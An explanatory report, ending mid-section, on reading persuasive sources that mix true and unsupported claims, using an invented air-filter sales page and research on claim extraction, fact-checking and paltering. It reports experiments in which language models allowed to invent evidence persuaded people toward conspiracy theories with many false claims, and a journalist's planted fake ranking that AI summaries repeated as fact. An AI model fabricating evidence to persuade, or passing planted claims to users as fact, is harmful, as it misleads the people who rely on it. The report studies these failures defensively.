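# How an AI assistant should read persuasive sources that mix real facts with dubious claims

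## What these documents are and what reading them well requires

Persuasive documents, such as company white papers, campaign briefs and sponsored product reviews, are written to get readers to believe, buy or support something. Many mix well-sourced facts with claims that have little or no evidence, and the author benefits if readers accept both.

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now read such documents for people. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies. A user may want a summary, a recommendation or a purchase, and the result depends on how the assistant handles the mix of facts and unsupported claims.

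### The Fernhill page

An invented document will serve as the running example. It is a web page by "Fernhill", a fictional maker of classroom air filters, and it makes four statements:

1. "Fine-particle pollution is linked to lower test scores." Fernhill cites published studies.
2. "In an independent laboratory's sealed chamber, our filter removed 95% of fine particles." A link leads to the laboratory's report.
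3. "Schools that installed it saw absences fall by 30%." There is no source.
4. "Every term a school waits costs its pupils learning."

An order form follows. Fernhill never mentions comparison schools, rival filters or the price. Suppose a reader looks up the studies and the laboratory report and finds that statements 1 and 2 are both accurate.

The 30% figure for absences is still unsupported after these checks. The cited studies concern pollution and test scores, and the laboratory measured particles in a chamber, so neither is evidence about absences. It is easy to miss this and believe the whole page because some of it has passed a check.

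The cynical mistake is to reject every claim because Fernhill sells the filter. A reader who does this ignores a real laboratory result that a school would want to know about. This mistake is usually called over-scepticism, which means rejecting or heavily discounting true claims because of who makes them or how they are framed.

A single middling score for the whole page, such as six out of ten, looks balanced but is too low for the laboratory result and too high for a number with no source. A school that receives the score cannot tell which part of the page to rely on.

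A careful reader judges each claim separately. A claim here is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. Calling a claim unsupported means only that it lacks adequate evidence. Absences may have fallen by 30% in the invented schools, but Fernhill has given no reason to think so.

### Why persuasive documents carry real facts

Sellers have good reason to use facts, because facts persuade. Sound research on air pollution helps Fernhill sell its filter, as it would help sell any filter. Readers who check a laboratory figure and find it correct are also more likely to trust the figures around it.

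None of this has to be dishonest. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which appeals openly to reason and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They concede that there may often be no clear line between the two, and give the selective use of facts as an example. So a reader cannot first sort documents into honest and dishonest ones and then read the honest ones less carefully.

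The best measurements of how much facts matter in persuasion come from experiments in which AI systems tried to persuade people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation. The researchers also randomly varied the model's instructions. Some versions asked for storytelling or moral reframing, one asked for facts and evidence, and a basic version read only "Be as persuasive as you can".

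The facts-and-evidence version did best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic version. Moral reframing did worse than the basic version. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation and called this count information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and density explained 44% of the variation in effect across all their conditions. Tailoring the message to the individual, a widely feared technique, added less than half a point.

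Most of those claims were accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals on a sample, put 81% of 466,769 claims on the accurate side of its scale. But accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the most persuasive models in the study. Under the facts-and-evidence instruction, it made more claims than under other instructions, and a smaller share of them were accurate (62% compared with 78%).

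The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the team told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. That test is weak, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But a second analysis, which accounted for the total number of claims, also found no sign that inaccurate ones added to persuasion. It is more likely that false claims simply accompany a high volume of claims.

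Readers do not seem to filter out inaccurate claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters. Across 13 conditions, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had made things up.

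In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford welcomes the 2025 results because they show that models persuade people with evidence and argument. That is a fair point. Stafford also expects a model that pushes falsehoods to lose the trust its influence depends on, but that requires people to notice the falsehoods.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four studies, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only ratings between 25 and 75 qualified. Each person then chatted with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. The table gives the average change in belief, in points, and the share of the model's supporting claims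 that scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

| Model and instruction | Rise when arguing for | Fall when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to invent evidence | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, truthful arguments only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to invent evidence | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
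| Grok 4, free to invent evidence | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, free to invent evidence | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it raised people's belief in a theory about as much as it lowered it when arguing against one. Requiring truthful arguments cut the increase by roughly two-thirds and barely changed the decrease, although the researchers label that comparison exploratory. In a seventh case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories regardless of its instructions, so belief fell by 14 points even when it was told to raise it.

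These findings matter to someone reading Fernhill's page because the pro-conspiracy case needed few false statements. In the first two studies, about three-quarters of GPT-4o's supporting claims were not labelled false. Even in the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points. A text can pass most of its fact-checks and still lead readers to a wrong conclusion, partly because true facts can mislead. When a second chatbot rebutted the specific false claims after the conversation, average belief fell below its starting level. Rebutting false claims one by one evidently works, at least immediately afterwards.

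These were conversations, and a web page can't respond to its reader. But Hackenburg and colleagues also tested one-way text, and found that a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, about three points less than a chat with the same model.

The audiences in all these experiments were human, but language models can be misled too. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that most of the models they tested accepted rumours that true posts suggested but did not establish. Text can also affect a model's judgement of a claim it doesn't address. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), five models judged statements about wind energy after being shown material on other subjects. All five became more likely to accept false statements, and on average acceptance of false statements rose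 by 14 points more than acceptance of true ones. Some of that gap may be an artefact, since the models already accepted about 89% of the true statements, which left less room for an increase.

### How the document reaches the assistant

What a misreading costs depends on who sees the document and who acts on it.

Suppose first that a head teacher pastes the Fernhill page into a chat and asks for a summary. The head teacher can go back to the original text, but the assistant might repeat the 30% figure without comment, and the head teacher might take that as approval. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models object to false statements less often when a user wants information than when the user asks for verification, so an assistant may pass over an error that it could have identified on request. Models also object less to false statements that the user attributes to a textbook than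 to those attributed to a friend.

Now suppose the head teacher asks which classroom filter is best, and the assistant finds the page by searching. The head teacher may never see the page or its order form, which is the plainest sign that the author is selling something. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes how little it can take to exploit this. Germain posted an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs on a personal website, with Germain in first place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries were repeating it as fact. The trick doesn't always work. A Business Insider reporter tried to take the title with a rival article and failed, perhaps because other pages, including the BBC's own debunking story, had by then repeated Germain's version. A made-up contest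 is also easier to manipulate because there are no honest sources to compete against. Still, few users would catch the problem by looking at the source. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by Chapekis and Lieb that people clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages showing one, so nearly all users rely on the assistant's reading instead of their own.

Finally, an agent is an assistant that carries out tasks itself, such as comparing products and placing orders. If a school's purchasing agent believes the absence figure, it may spend the school's money on an unsupported claim, perhaps without any person having weighed it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this kind of influence in money. They showed models two products with the same price, ratings and specifications, and added one promotional sentence to one of them,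 such as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." Then they raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. Six conditions looked equally strong at equal prices, with the promoted product winning at least 95% of choices in each, but the price premium needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Buecheler and colleagues point out that a popularity claim can carry real information, so giving it some weight is not necessarily irrational, though the models in these trials had no evidence for the claim beyond the seller's statement.

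### Prior, posterior, likelihood ratio and calibration

To judge each claim separately, a reader needs a finer scale than "true" and "false", and can use probability. The prior is the probability the reader gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability after seeing it. The reader updates the prior using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

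A gardener thinks there is a 20% chance that a mole lives under the lawn. One morning a fresh heap of soil appears. The gardener would expect a heap on 60% of mornings if there were a mole, and on 5% if there weren't, because the neighbour's dog also digs. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 5, which is 12. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by the ratio gives 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, so the posterior probability is 75%.

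If the dog had been as likely as a mole to dig a heap, the ratio would have been 1 and the probability would have stayed at 20%, however impressive the heap.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove true. If the gardener is well calibrated, about three in four of the claims they call 75% likely will be true. Calibration can only be measured over many judgements, so a single judgement about a mole can't show whether the gardener is well calibrated.

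### The task, step by step

An assistant that reads a document like Fernhill's has this work to do, in this order:

1. Split the text into separate claims that evidence could confirm or refute.
2. Work out what readers will come away believing that the author never stated, and what the author left out.
3. Check the claims against evidence from outside the document.
4. Judge how often the source is right about matters of this kind.
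5. Weigh what the source gains if readers believe it, and how far it cares about their good.
6. Combine these findings into a confidence for each claim.
7. Tell the user which claims hold up, which lack support and how sure the assistant is of each.

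## Splitting the text into claims that can be checked

A single sentence can make several claims, some true and some false. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of an AI-written summary which says that some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. The sentence contains four claims: airlines make the argument about weather, airlines make it about labour, experts dispute it about weather, and experts dispute it about labour. In the interview being summarised, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. Only the third claim is therefore false, and a reader who checks the sentence as a whole could easily miss the error.

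Researchers have built software to do this splitting. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) breaks AI-written biographies into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and reports the share that a reference source supports. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) also rewrites each statement so that it makes sense on its own, then looks it up on Google. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a successor called Claimify, built at Microsoft Research.

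### How Claimify works

Claimify takes a question and an AI-written answer and splits the answer into sentences. A language model then processes each sentence in three stages, using the question and some neighbouring sentences as context.

In the selection stage, the model drops sentences that contain nothing verifiable, keeps those that are entirely verifiable, and rewrites the rest to leave only the verifiable parts.

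In the disambiguation stage, the model looks for wording with more than one meaning. A fact-checker can't check "They will update the policy next year" without knowing who "they" are, which policy is meant and which year. The grammar of a sentence can also be ambiguous. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both at each company, or energy at one and agriculture at the other. The model resolves an ambiguity only if the context would lead most readers to the same interpretation. For example, they would probably agree if the context described Company A as a maker of solar panels and Company B as a business that saves water on farms. Otherwise, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and sets all of it aside, including any parts that are clear.

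A sentence can leave unclear whether a conclusion came from the source or the writer, and this ambiguity is particularly useful to a seller. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence in which John emphasises the support he received in his career, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". John may have made the point about mentorship, or the writer may have added it. A seller could similarly write "The laboratory measured 95% removal, confirming that the filter protects pupils" when the laboratory had never mentioned pupils.

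Finally, in the decomposition stage, the model breaks the clarified sentence into separate claims. It puts any inferred context in square brackets so that a fact-checker can tell it from the author's words.

A tool that must not misquote its source can reasonably set ambiguous sentences aside, but doing so is risky with persuasive documents, where the vague sentences may be the ones that most need a warning. Fernhill's third statement, for example, could mean that absences fell by 30% at every school or that they fell by 30% on average. An assistant should keep such a statement and tell the user what is unclear.

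### What a usable claim looks like

Metropolitansky and Larson judge extracted claims by three criteria:

- Entailment: if the source text is true, the claim must be true as well. "Fernhill's filter removes 95% of fine particles from classrooms" fails, because Fernhill's sentence is about a sealed chamber.
- Coverage: the claims together must capture everything verifiable in the text and leave out the rest. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good splitter extracts the two numbers and drops "iconic".
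- Decontextualization: each claim must keep its original meaning when read alone.

They don't score how finely a method splits claims, because there is no natural point at which to stop. A claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into one claim per state, and then into even smaller claims such as "California exists".

It is harder to decide how much context a claim needs. Researchers have usually asked people whether a claim is clear by itself, but Metropolitansky and Larson find this too subjective. They propose asking whether the missing context would change the verdict. Suppose that John Smith defends government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles, and a splitter extracts "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim is clear by itself, but a fact-checker might discover that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and wrongly mark it false.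 A claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency looks incomplete, but it needs no more context because only one court fits.

The test has three steps:

1. Write the fullest version of the claim, with all the relevant context.
2. Search for evidence on the short version and the full version separately.
3. Judge each version against its own evidence and compare the verdicts.

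If the short and full versions of a claim get different verdicts, the short version has lost something important. Matching verdicts are usually a good sign, but the two versions can pass for different reasons. For example, a search for "Miller has been described as an architect" may find a Miller who designs buildings, when the source meant that Stephen Miller was an architect of Trump's immigration policies. The researchers therefore also check whether the evidence for the short version supports the full one.

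The same thing could happen to Fernhill's laboratory result. Suppose a trial in an ordinary classroom, where people open doors and windows, measured only 60% removal. A fact-checker who found that trial might call the claim "Fernhill's filter removed 95% of fine particles" false, but the version that mentions the sealed chamber would still be true.

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a simpler safeguard. The software requires every named person, organisation and place, and every date and amount, to appear in at least one extracted claim, because losing one can reverse a verdict. This would keep the 95% figure but not the words "sealed chamber", which are neither a name nor a number.

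Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other splitters, SAFE, VeriScore and DnD, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. All four used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Claims that the source entails | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details left out | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 80.6 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 87.4 | 26.2 | 78.2 |
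| VeriScore | 99.2 | 56.1 | 96.9 | 78.3 |
| DnD | 89.1 | 92.2 | 19.5 | 78.4 |

VeriScore extracts claims conservatively and misses nearly half of the verifiable details, while SAFE and DnD capture most of them along with a lot of opinion. This is partly because SAFE and DnD have no instructions for sentences without factual claims.

Researchers often summarise this kind of trade-off with a score called F1, which combines precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of the details a method captured that were verifiable, and recall is the share of the verifiable details that it captured:

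F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

VeriScore has a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 56.1%, which gives an F1 of 71.5%. That is below the ordinary average of the two, 77.4%, because F1 gives more weight to the lower score. Claimify's F1 is 91.9%.

Claimify has a large advantage in coverage but an advantage of only about two points in context. With a different search engine, its lead over VeriScore was too small to rule out chance. All the texts were chatbot answers that weren't written to sell anything, so Claimify's performance on sales copy is unknown.

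### Opinions and reported statements

Persuasive writers often put an opinion and a fact in the same sentence. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) has a "Buried Fact" rule that instructs its model to extract only the factual core, so "The innovative Company X released Product Y" becomes "Company X released Product Y". If Fernhill had written "our remarkable filter removed 95% of fine particles in a sealed chamber", an assistant would check everything except "remarkable". It should still note the word as part of the page's framing, which is the selection, order and wording that steer how readers interpret facts.

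When splitting the text, Liu and colleagues keep negations and hedges, since "may reduce absences" is a much weaker claim than "reduces absences". They also tell the model to look for the missing half of any comparison. Fernhill's "fall by 30%" needs a starting point, because a fall from an ordinary year would mean more than a fall from a winter with a flu outbreak.

Reported statements need particular care because a fact-checker can confuse whether someone said something with whether it is true. A recording can prove that a head teacher said absences had halved, but only attendance records can show that they had. Liu and colleagues avoid this confusion by treating the act of reporting as the fact to extract, so "Critics described the movie as thrilling" becomes a fact about the critics' opinion.

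A testimonial on a sales page involves two claims, that a customer said something and that what the customer said is true. Verifying the quotation establishes only the first, but the seller hopes readers will believe the second. An assistant should write down both claims, note that the page only implies the second, and give each its own verdict.

### The Fernhill page as a list of claims

Here is the invented page again, split by these rules. A claim is checkable if some evidence could settle it, even if Fernhill doesn't provide that evidence. It is vague if the wording doesn't make clear what evidence would settle it. An evaluative statement is about what is good or what someone should do.

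| | Claim | Kind | What would settle it, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Fine-particle pollution is associated with lower test scores. | Checkable | Published research |
| 1b | The studies that Fernhill cites report this association. | Checkable | The studies themselves |
| 2a | The laboratory's report gives a figure of 95% for fine particles removed by Fernhill's filter in a sealed chamber. | Checkable | The linked report |
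| 2b | The filter did remove 95% of fine particles in that chamber. | Checkable | The laboratory's methods, or a repeat of the test |
| 2c | The laboratory is independent of Fernhill. | Checkable | Records of ownership and payment |
| 3a | Some schools have installed Fernhill's filter. | Checkable | The names of the schools |
| 3b | Absences at those schools fell by 30%. | Checkable | Attendance records, with the period, the starting point and whether 30% is an average |
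| 4a | Pupils learn less in every term that their school goes without the filter. | Vague | How much less, and by what measure |
| 4b | Schools should not wait to buy the filter. | Evaluative | A judgement about priorities as well as facts |

Claim 1a uses "associated" because "linked" doesn't commit Fernhill to a cause. There is no row for the idea that the filter reduced absences, since Fernhill never states it. A list of claims can't capture everything a text suggests. In the MontageLie benchmark, for example, researchers arrange true statements to tell a false story.

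### Does splitting make verdicts more accurate?

Splitting adds cost and gives a system more chances to make mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether the verdicts improve enough to justify it.

In 2024, Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from splitting claims before checking them. They used ten sets of claims that people had already checked against documents, splitting the claims in all but one set, where they were already in small pieces. Most claims produced two to four atomic facts, and a claim passed only if the document supported all of them. GPT-4's accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported claims, rose from 75.3% to 75.6%. Among seven smaller fact-checking models, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Splitting also took two to four times as much computation. However, the models were given the relevant document, and Tang and colleagues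 accept that splitting may still be necessary to find evidence.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues suspected that earlier studies disagreed because of how they matched evidence to claims (*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, 2026). They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false. The table shows the model's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for true and false rumours. A model can't get a high macro-F1 by always giving the more common answer.

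| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

The best result was about 0.06 higher than the result for unsplit rumours, but the model had been given the correct verdict on every sub-claim as well as matched evidence. With matched evidence alone, it did slightly worse than with no splitting. On a second dataset, MMM-Fact, where the model had no labels and saw all the evidence repeated for each sub-claim, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688. On a third dataset, about COVID-19, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

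A working system has to produce its own verdicts on the sub-claims, and some will be wrong. Akhter and colleagues compared labels from two models. Qwen3-14B labelled 16% of sub-claims unverified, while a smaller network trained on the rumours labelled 35% unverified. Qwen's labels were better overall, with a macro-F1 of 57% compared with 46%, but with matched evidence the final verdicts were almost equally good (0.596 and 0.584). Akhter and colleagues attribute this to the smaller network's abstentions, but they did not test abstention separately, and that network's final scores varied widely between runs.

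Abstaining when the evidence is weak also makes sense in theory. A wrong verdict on a sub-claim pushes the final judgement in the wrong direction, whereas an abstention works like a likelihood ratio of 1. It leaves the odds unchanged, and new evidence can still decide the question. However, a cautious checker can miss false sub-claims. The smaller network recognised only 4% of them, while Qwen recognised 31%.

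Splitting a claim into sub-questions can also distract a model. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) tested the small model Llama 3.1 8B on claims that involve numbers and dates. The model reasoned through each claim ten times, and a second model picked the most convincing attempt. Adding yes-or-no sub-questions lowered macro-F1 from 53.2% to 51.8%. Some sub-questions were about side issues, and the model abandoned sound reasoning to pursue them, a failure the researchers call reasoning drift.

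Even with a stronger model, splitting short claims did not improve the results. When Liu and colleagues gave the much larger Qwen3.5-397B both the claim and the evidence, it scored 86.2% by judging the claim directly, 85.9% with their own splitting method, and 83.6% and 81.1% with two older splitting methods.

The evidence for splitting is stronger for long texts that mix true and false claims, like the documents in this report. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compares several splitters, including one that produces fewer than two pieces per text. On long chatbot answers, the system with that splitter approved 94% of the fully supported answers but caught only 8% of those with unsupported material. The system with the researchers' own splitter, which produced about 31 pieces per answer, caught 50% of the answers with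 unsupported material but approved only 61% of the fully supported ones. The two systems also used different models for checking, so splitting may not explain the whole difference. But splitting plausibly helps, as the researchers argue, because a search based on a long mixed passage is unlikely to find the evidence against one sentence in it.

Splitting a text into more claims can make checking less accurate. Across all of Magomere and colleagues' tests, their splitter produced about 8 sub-claims on average and led to a macro-F1 of 71.8%, while FActScore's method produced about 23 and led to 65.5%. Some of FActScore's sub-claims were trivial, such as a statement that 12 February 2025 is a date. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* that the best claim size also depends on the model that does the checking. One model they tested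 was most confident with claims that contained two facts.

An assistant should therefore split a document only where its parts could receive different verdicts or need different evidence. The particle figure and the absence figure on Fernhill's page should be separate claims, because one laboratory report cannot settle both. The assistant does not need to list the existence of fine particles as another claim.

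### Combining the verdicts

Even if most of a page's claims are true, the assistant shouldn't conclude that the page is reliable, because a reader may act on one that is false. Suppose someone obtained the attendance records and found that absences at Fernhill's schools had not fallen at all, while claims 1a to 3a all proved true. Six of the seven checkable claims would be true, so an assistant that went with the majority would call the page reliable. A school that wanted to reduce absences would then buy the filter because of the one false claim.

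A writer can also easily get a majority of true claims by adding true but unimportant facts. A splitter can do the same by accident when it cuts a true sentence into many trivial pieces. Both inflate scores such as FActScore, which measure the share of claims that are supported.

Lu and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both use the weakest-link rule, under which the whole is true only if every part is true. This is logically right for a sentence that asserts several things together, but it compounds the checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects one true sub-claim in twenty, and its mistakes are independent, a completely true sentence split into 8 parts would pass 66% of the time (0.95^8), and one split into 23 parts only 31%. Liu and colleagues report this kind of error in their own system, which rejected too many supported claims because one failed part was enough to reject the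 whole claim.

Applying the weakest-link rule to a whole document makes an assistant too sceptical. One false figure about absences would lead it to reject everything on Fernhill's page, including the accurate laboratory result.

For long answers, Magomere and colleagues use a compromise, the harmonic mean, which F1 also uses to combine precision and recall. Low values pull it down sharply. If a checker gives three claims a 95% probability of being true and a fourth 5%, the ordinary average is 73% but the harmonic mean is only 17%. The text passes if the harmonic mean is above 50%. But a writer can defeat this rule too by adding enough true claims. With twenty claims at 95% and one at 5%, the harmonic mean is 51%, so the text passes.

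The remaining option is to report a verdict on each claim and no overall verdict. Akhter and colleagues leave a systematic comparison of combination rules to future work, so the choice has to rest mainly on reasoning. Separate verdicts are best for a document like Fernhill's, because the claims concern different questions and a school may care about only one of them. Within a compound sentence, the assistant can use the weakest-link rule if it says which part failed. If no part is false but one is unverified, the sentence is unverified.

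## Finding what the document implies and what it leaves out

A head teacher who finishes Fernhill's page will probably believe that the filter reduces absences. This belief has no row in the list of claims, so an assistant could check every row without examining it. It is an implied claim, something a text leads readers to believe without stating it. An assistant looking for implied claims must also look for what the author left out, because a missing fact often allows a false belief to form.

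### How readers hear more than a text states

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of implied meaning in "Logic and Conversation", a 1967 lecture published in 1975. An encyclopedia article, *Conversational Implicature*, illustrates it with the sentence "Amanda and Beau fell in love and got married." Most people conclude that the couple fell in love before the wedding, but the sentence would also be true if they had married first. Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature.

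In Grice's account, listeners infer implicatures because they assume the speaker is cooperating. A cooperative speaker gives enough information, has evidence for it, stays relevant and presents it in a sensible order. If the wedding had come first, such a speaker would have mentioned it first. Readers of Fernhill's page reason in the same way, usually without noticing. A fall in absences is relevant to a page about filters only if the filters had something to do with it, so readers infer that the filters caused the fall.

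An assistant can tell an implied claim from a stated one by checking whether the speaker could withdraw it without contradiction. "They fell in love and got married" implies that they fell in love first, but a speaker can add "but not in that order". Fernhill could add "although we don't know why" to its sentence about absences, and the sentence would be just as true, but it would contradict itself if it added "although absences didn't fall".

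*Saying, meaning, and implicating* describes implicature as meaning something without saying it, so it depends on the writer's intention. But an assistant can't see what Fernhill's copywriter meant, and a school that buys a filter because of a false belief loses the same money whether or not the copywriter intended that belief. The term "implied claim" is therefore broader and covers anything ordinary readers would take from the text, intended or not.

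The assumption of cooperation often fails in persuasive writing. One problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists for theories like Grice's is that speakers often have other goals. A seller, for example, wants to inform readers but also to get them to order.

### Misleading with true statements

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". In one example, a used car has failed to start twice in the past year. When a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems, the seller replies that it drives smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather. Rogers and colleagues distinguish this from a lie, because every statement is true, and from an omission, in which the seller would simply leave the buyer's mistaken belief uncorrected.

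In one of their experiments, 80 students each played the owner of a plot of land that would be worth much more to a commercial developer than to a residential one. Trained research assistants played buyers who secretly planned a commercial development. When a student asked about the plan, the buyer told the truth, lied, or gave a true but misleading answer: "We have only ever developed residential property before."

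| Buyer's answer | Sellers who then believed the plan was commercial | Average price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between the misleading answer and the lie were small enough to be due to chance. When the sellers later learned the real plan, they also rated the buyers who gave the misleading answer about as dishonest as those who lied.

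The sample was small, but the effect was very large. One of the five authors, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations of data manipulation in other papers, so it matters who collected these data. Many Co-Authors has a page, *Living #49*, that records where the paper's data came from. On it, three of the other four authors state that Gino did not help collect the data for this experiment, and the fourth doesn't know.

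### Order that suggests a cause

Suppose Fernhill's page also included a short account from one school: "A flu outbreak emptied our classrooms. We installed the filter. Absences fell." Each sentence is true, so a checker that verified them separately would find nothing wrong. But the school installed the filter in March, after absences had already fallen in February.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether software detects this kind of deception. Their benchmark, MontageLie, has 1,303 items, each containing a literary text or television transcript and a correct summary of it. To make a false summary, GPT-4o-mini split the correct one into events, the researchers' software shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary as if they had happened in that order. In one story, Mike is violent towards Amy, and she later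 goes out with John. The false summary puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

Each item has four false summaries, which differ in how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. In the "easy" version 80% to 90% of pairs are wrong, and in the "extreme" version only 5% to 15% are. Fernhill's story has three events, so it has three pairs, and one of them is wrong (33%). That would make it "hard", the level just below extreme. Human reviewers checked a sample of 50 items and judged that, at every level, at least 96% of the false summaries had changed the meaning and at least 98% had kept the events themselves intact.

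The researchers tested evaluators, programs that score how well a summary matches its source. They measured each evaluator by its AUC-ROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen correct summary a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A perfect evaluator gets 100%, and one that guesses gets 50%. The table shows some of the results.

| Evaluator | What it judges | Easy | Extreme | Average of four levels |
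|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole summary | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Whole summary | 61.1 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| AlignScore | Separate sentences | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| FActScore | Separate facts | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| DoveScore | Facts and their order | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

No existing evaluator averaged above 65%, and FActScore, which checks each small fact separately, did no better than guessing. GPT-4o-mini, the model FActScore used for checking, scored almost 14 points higher when it read the whole summary. Splitting the text removed the evidence of deception because the true and false versions contain the same facts.

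Zheng and colleagues propose a repair, DoveScore. It separates events from descriptions such as "octopuses have three hearts", for which order doesn't matter. Then it checks each fact, and compares the order of the correct events in the summary with their order in the source:

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

Here α is the share of the facts that are events, E is the share of events that are correct, D is the share of descriptions that are correct, and O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Fernhill's story has three correct events and no descriptions, so α and E are both 1. One of its three event pairs is in the wrong order, so O and the final score are both 0.67. A method that only counted true facts would give the story a perfect score of 1.

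On average, DoveScore scores almost 15 points higher than FActScore but only one point higher than GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, and on the extreme level it scores slightly lower than GPT-4o-mini. So DoveScore mostly recovers the accuracy lost by splitting the text into separate claims. It also checks only for events in a false order, so it would not flag a true story that left out a needed comparison.

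GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and current models may do much better on the same stories. But a stronger model would not fix this problem in FActScore, which judges facts one at a time and never considers their order. Recent evidence also suggests that models still fill gaps between true statements too readily. When Hu and colleagues tested 14 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families in 2026, 12 accepted more than 65% of rumours that the true posts they were given did not establish. Acceptance stayed above 50% after a majority vote among five runs, and when another model reviewed the evidence. Agreement among readers of the same posts adds no new evidence, because they can all make the same mistaken connection.

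### Missing comparisons and denominators

Numbers can mislead when readers have nothing to compare them with. A Chicago Tribune headline from the start of the COVID-19 vaccination campaign began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that US health authorities were investigating. The headline didn't claim that the vaccine had killed the doctor, but many readers would have thought it likely.

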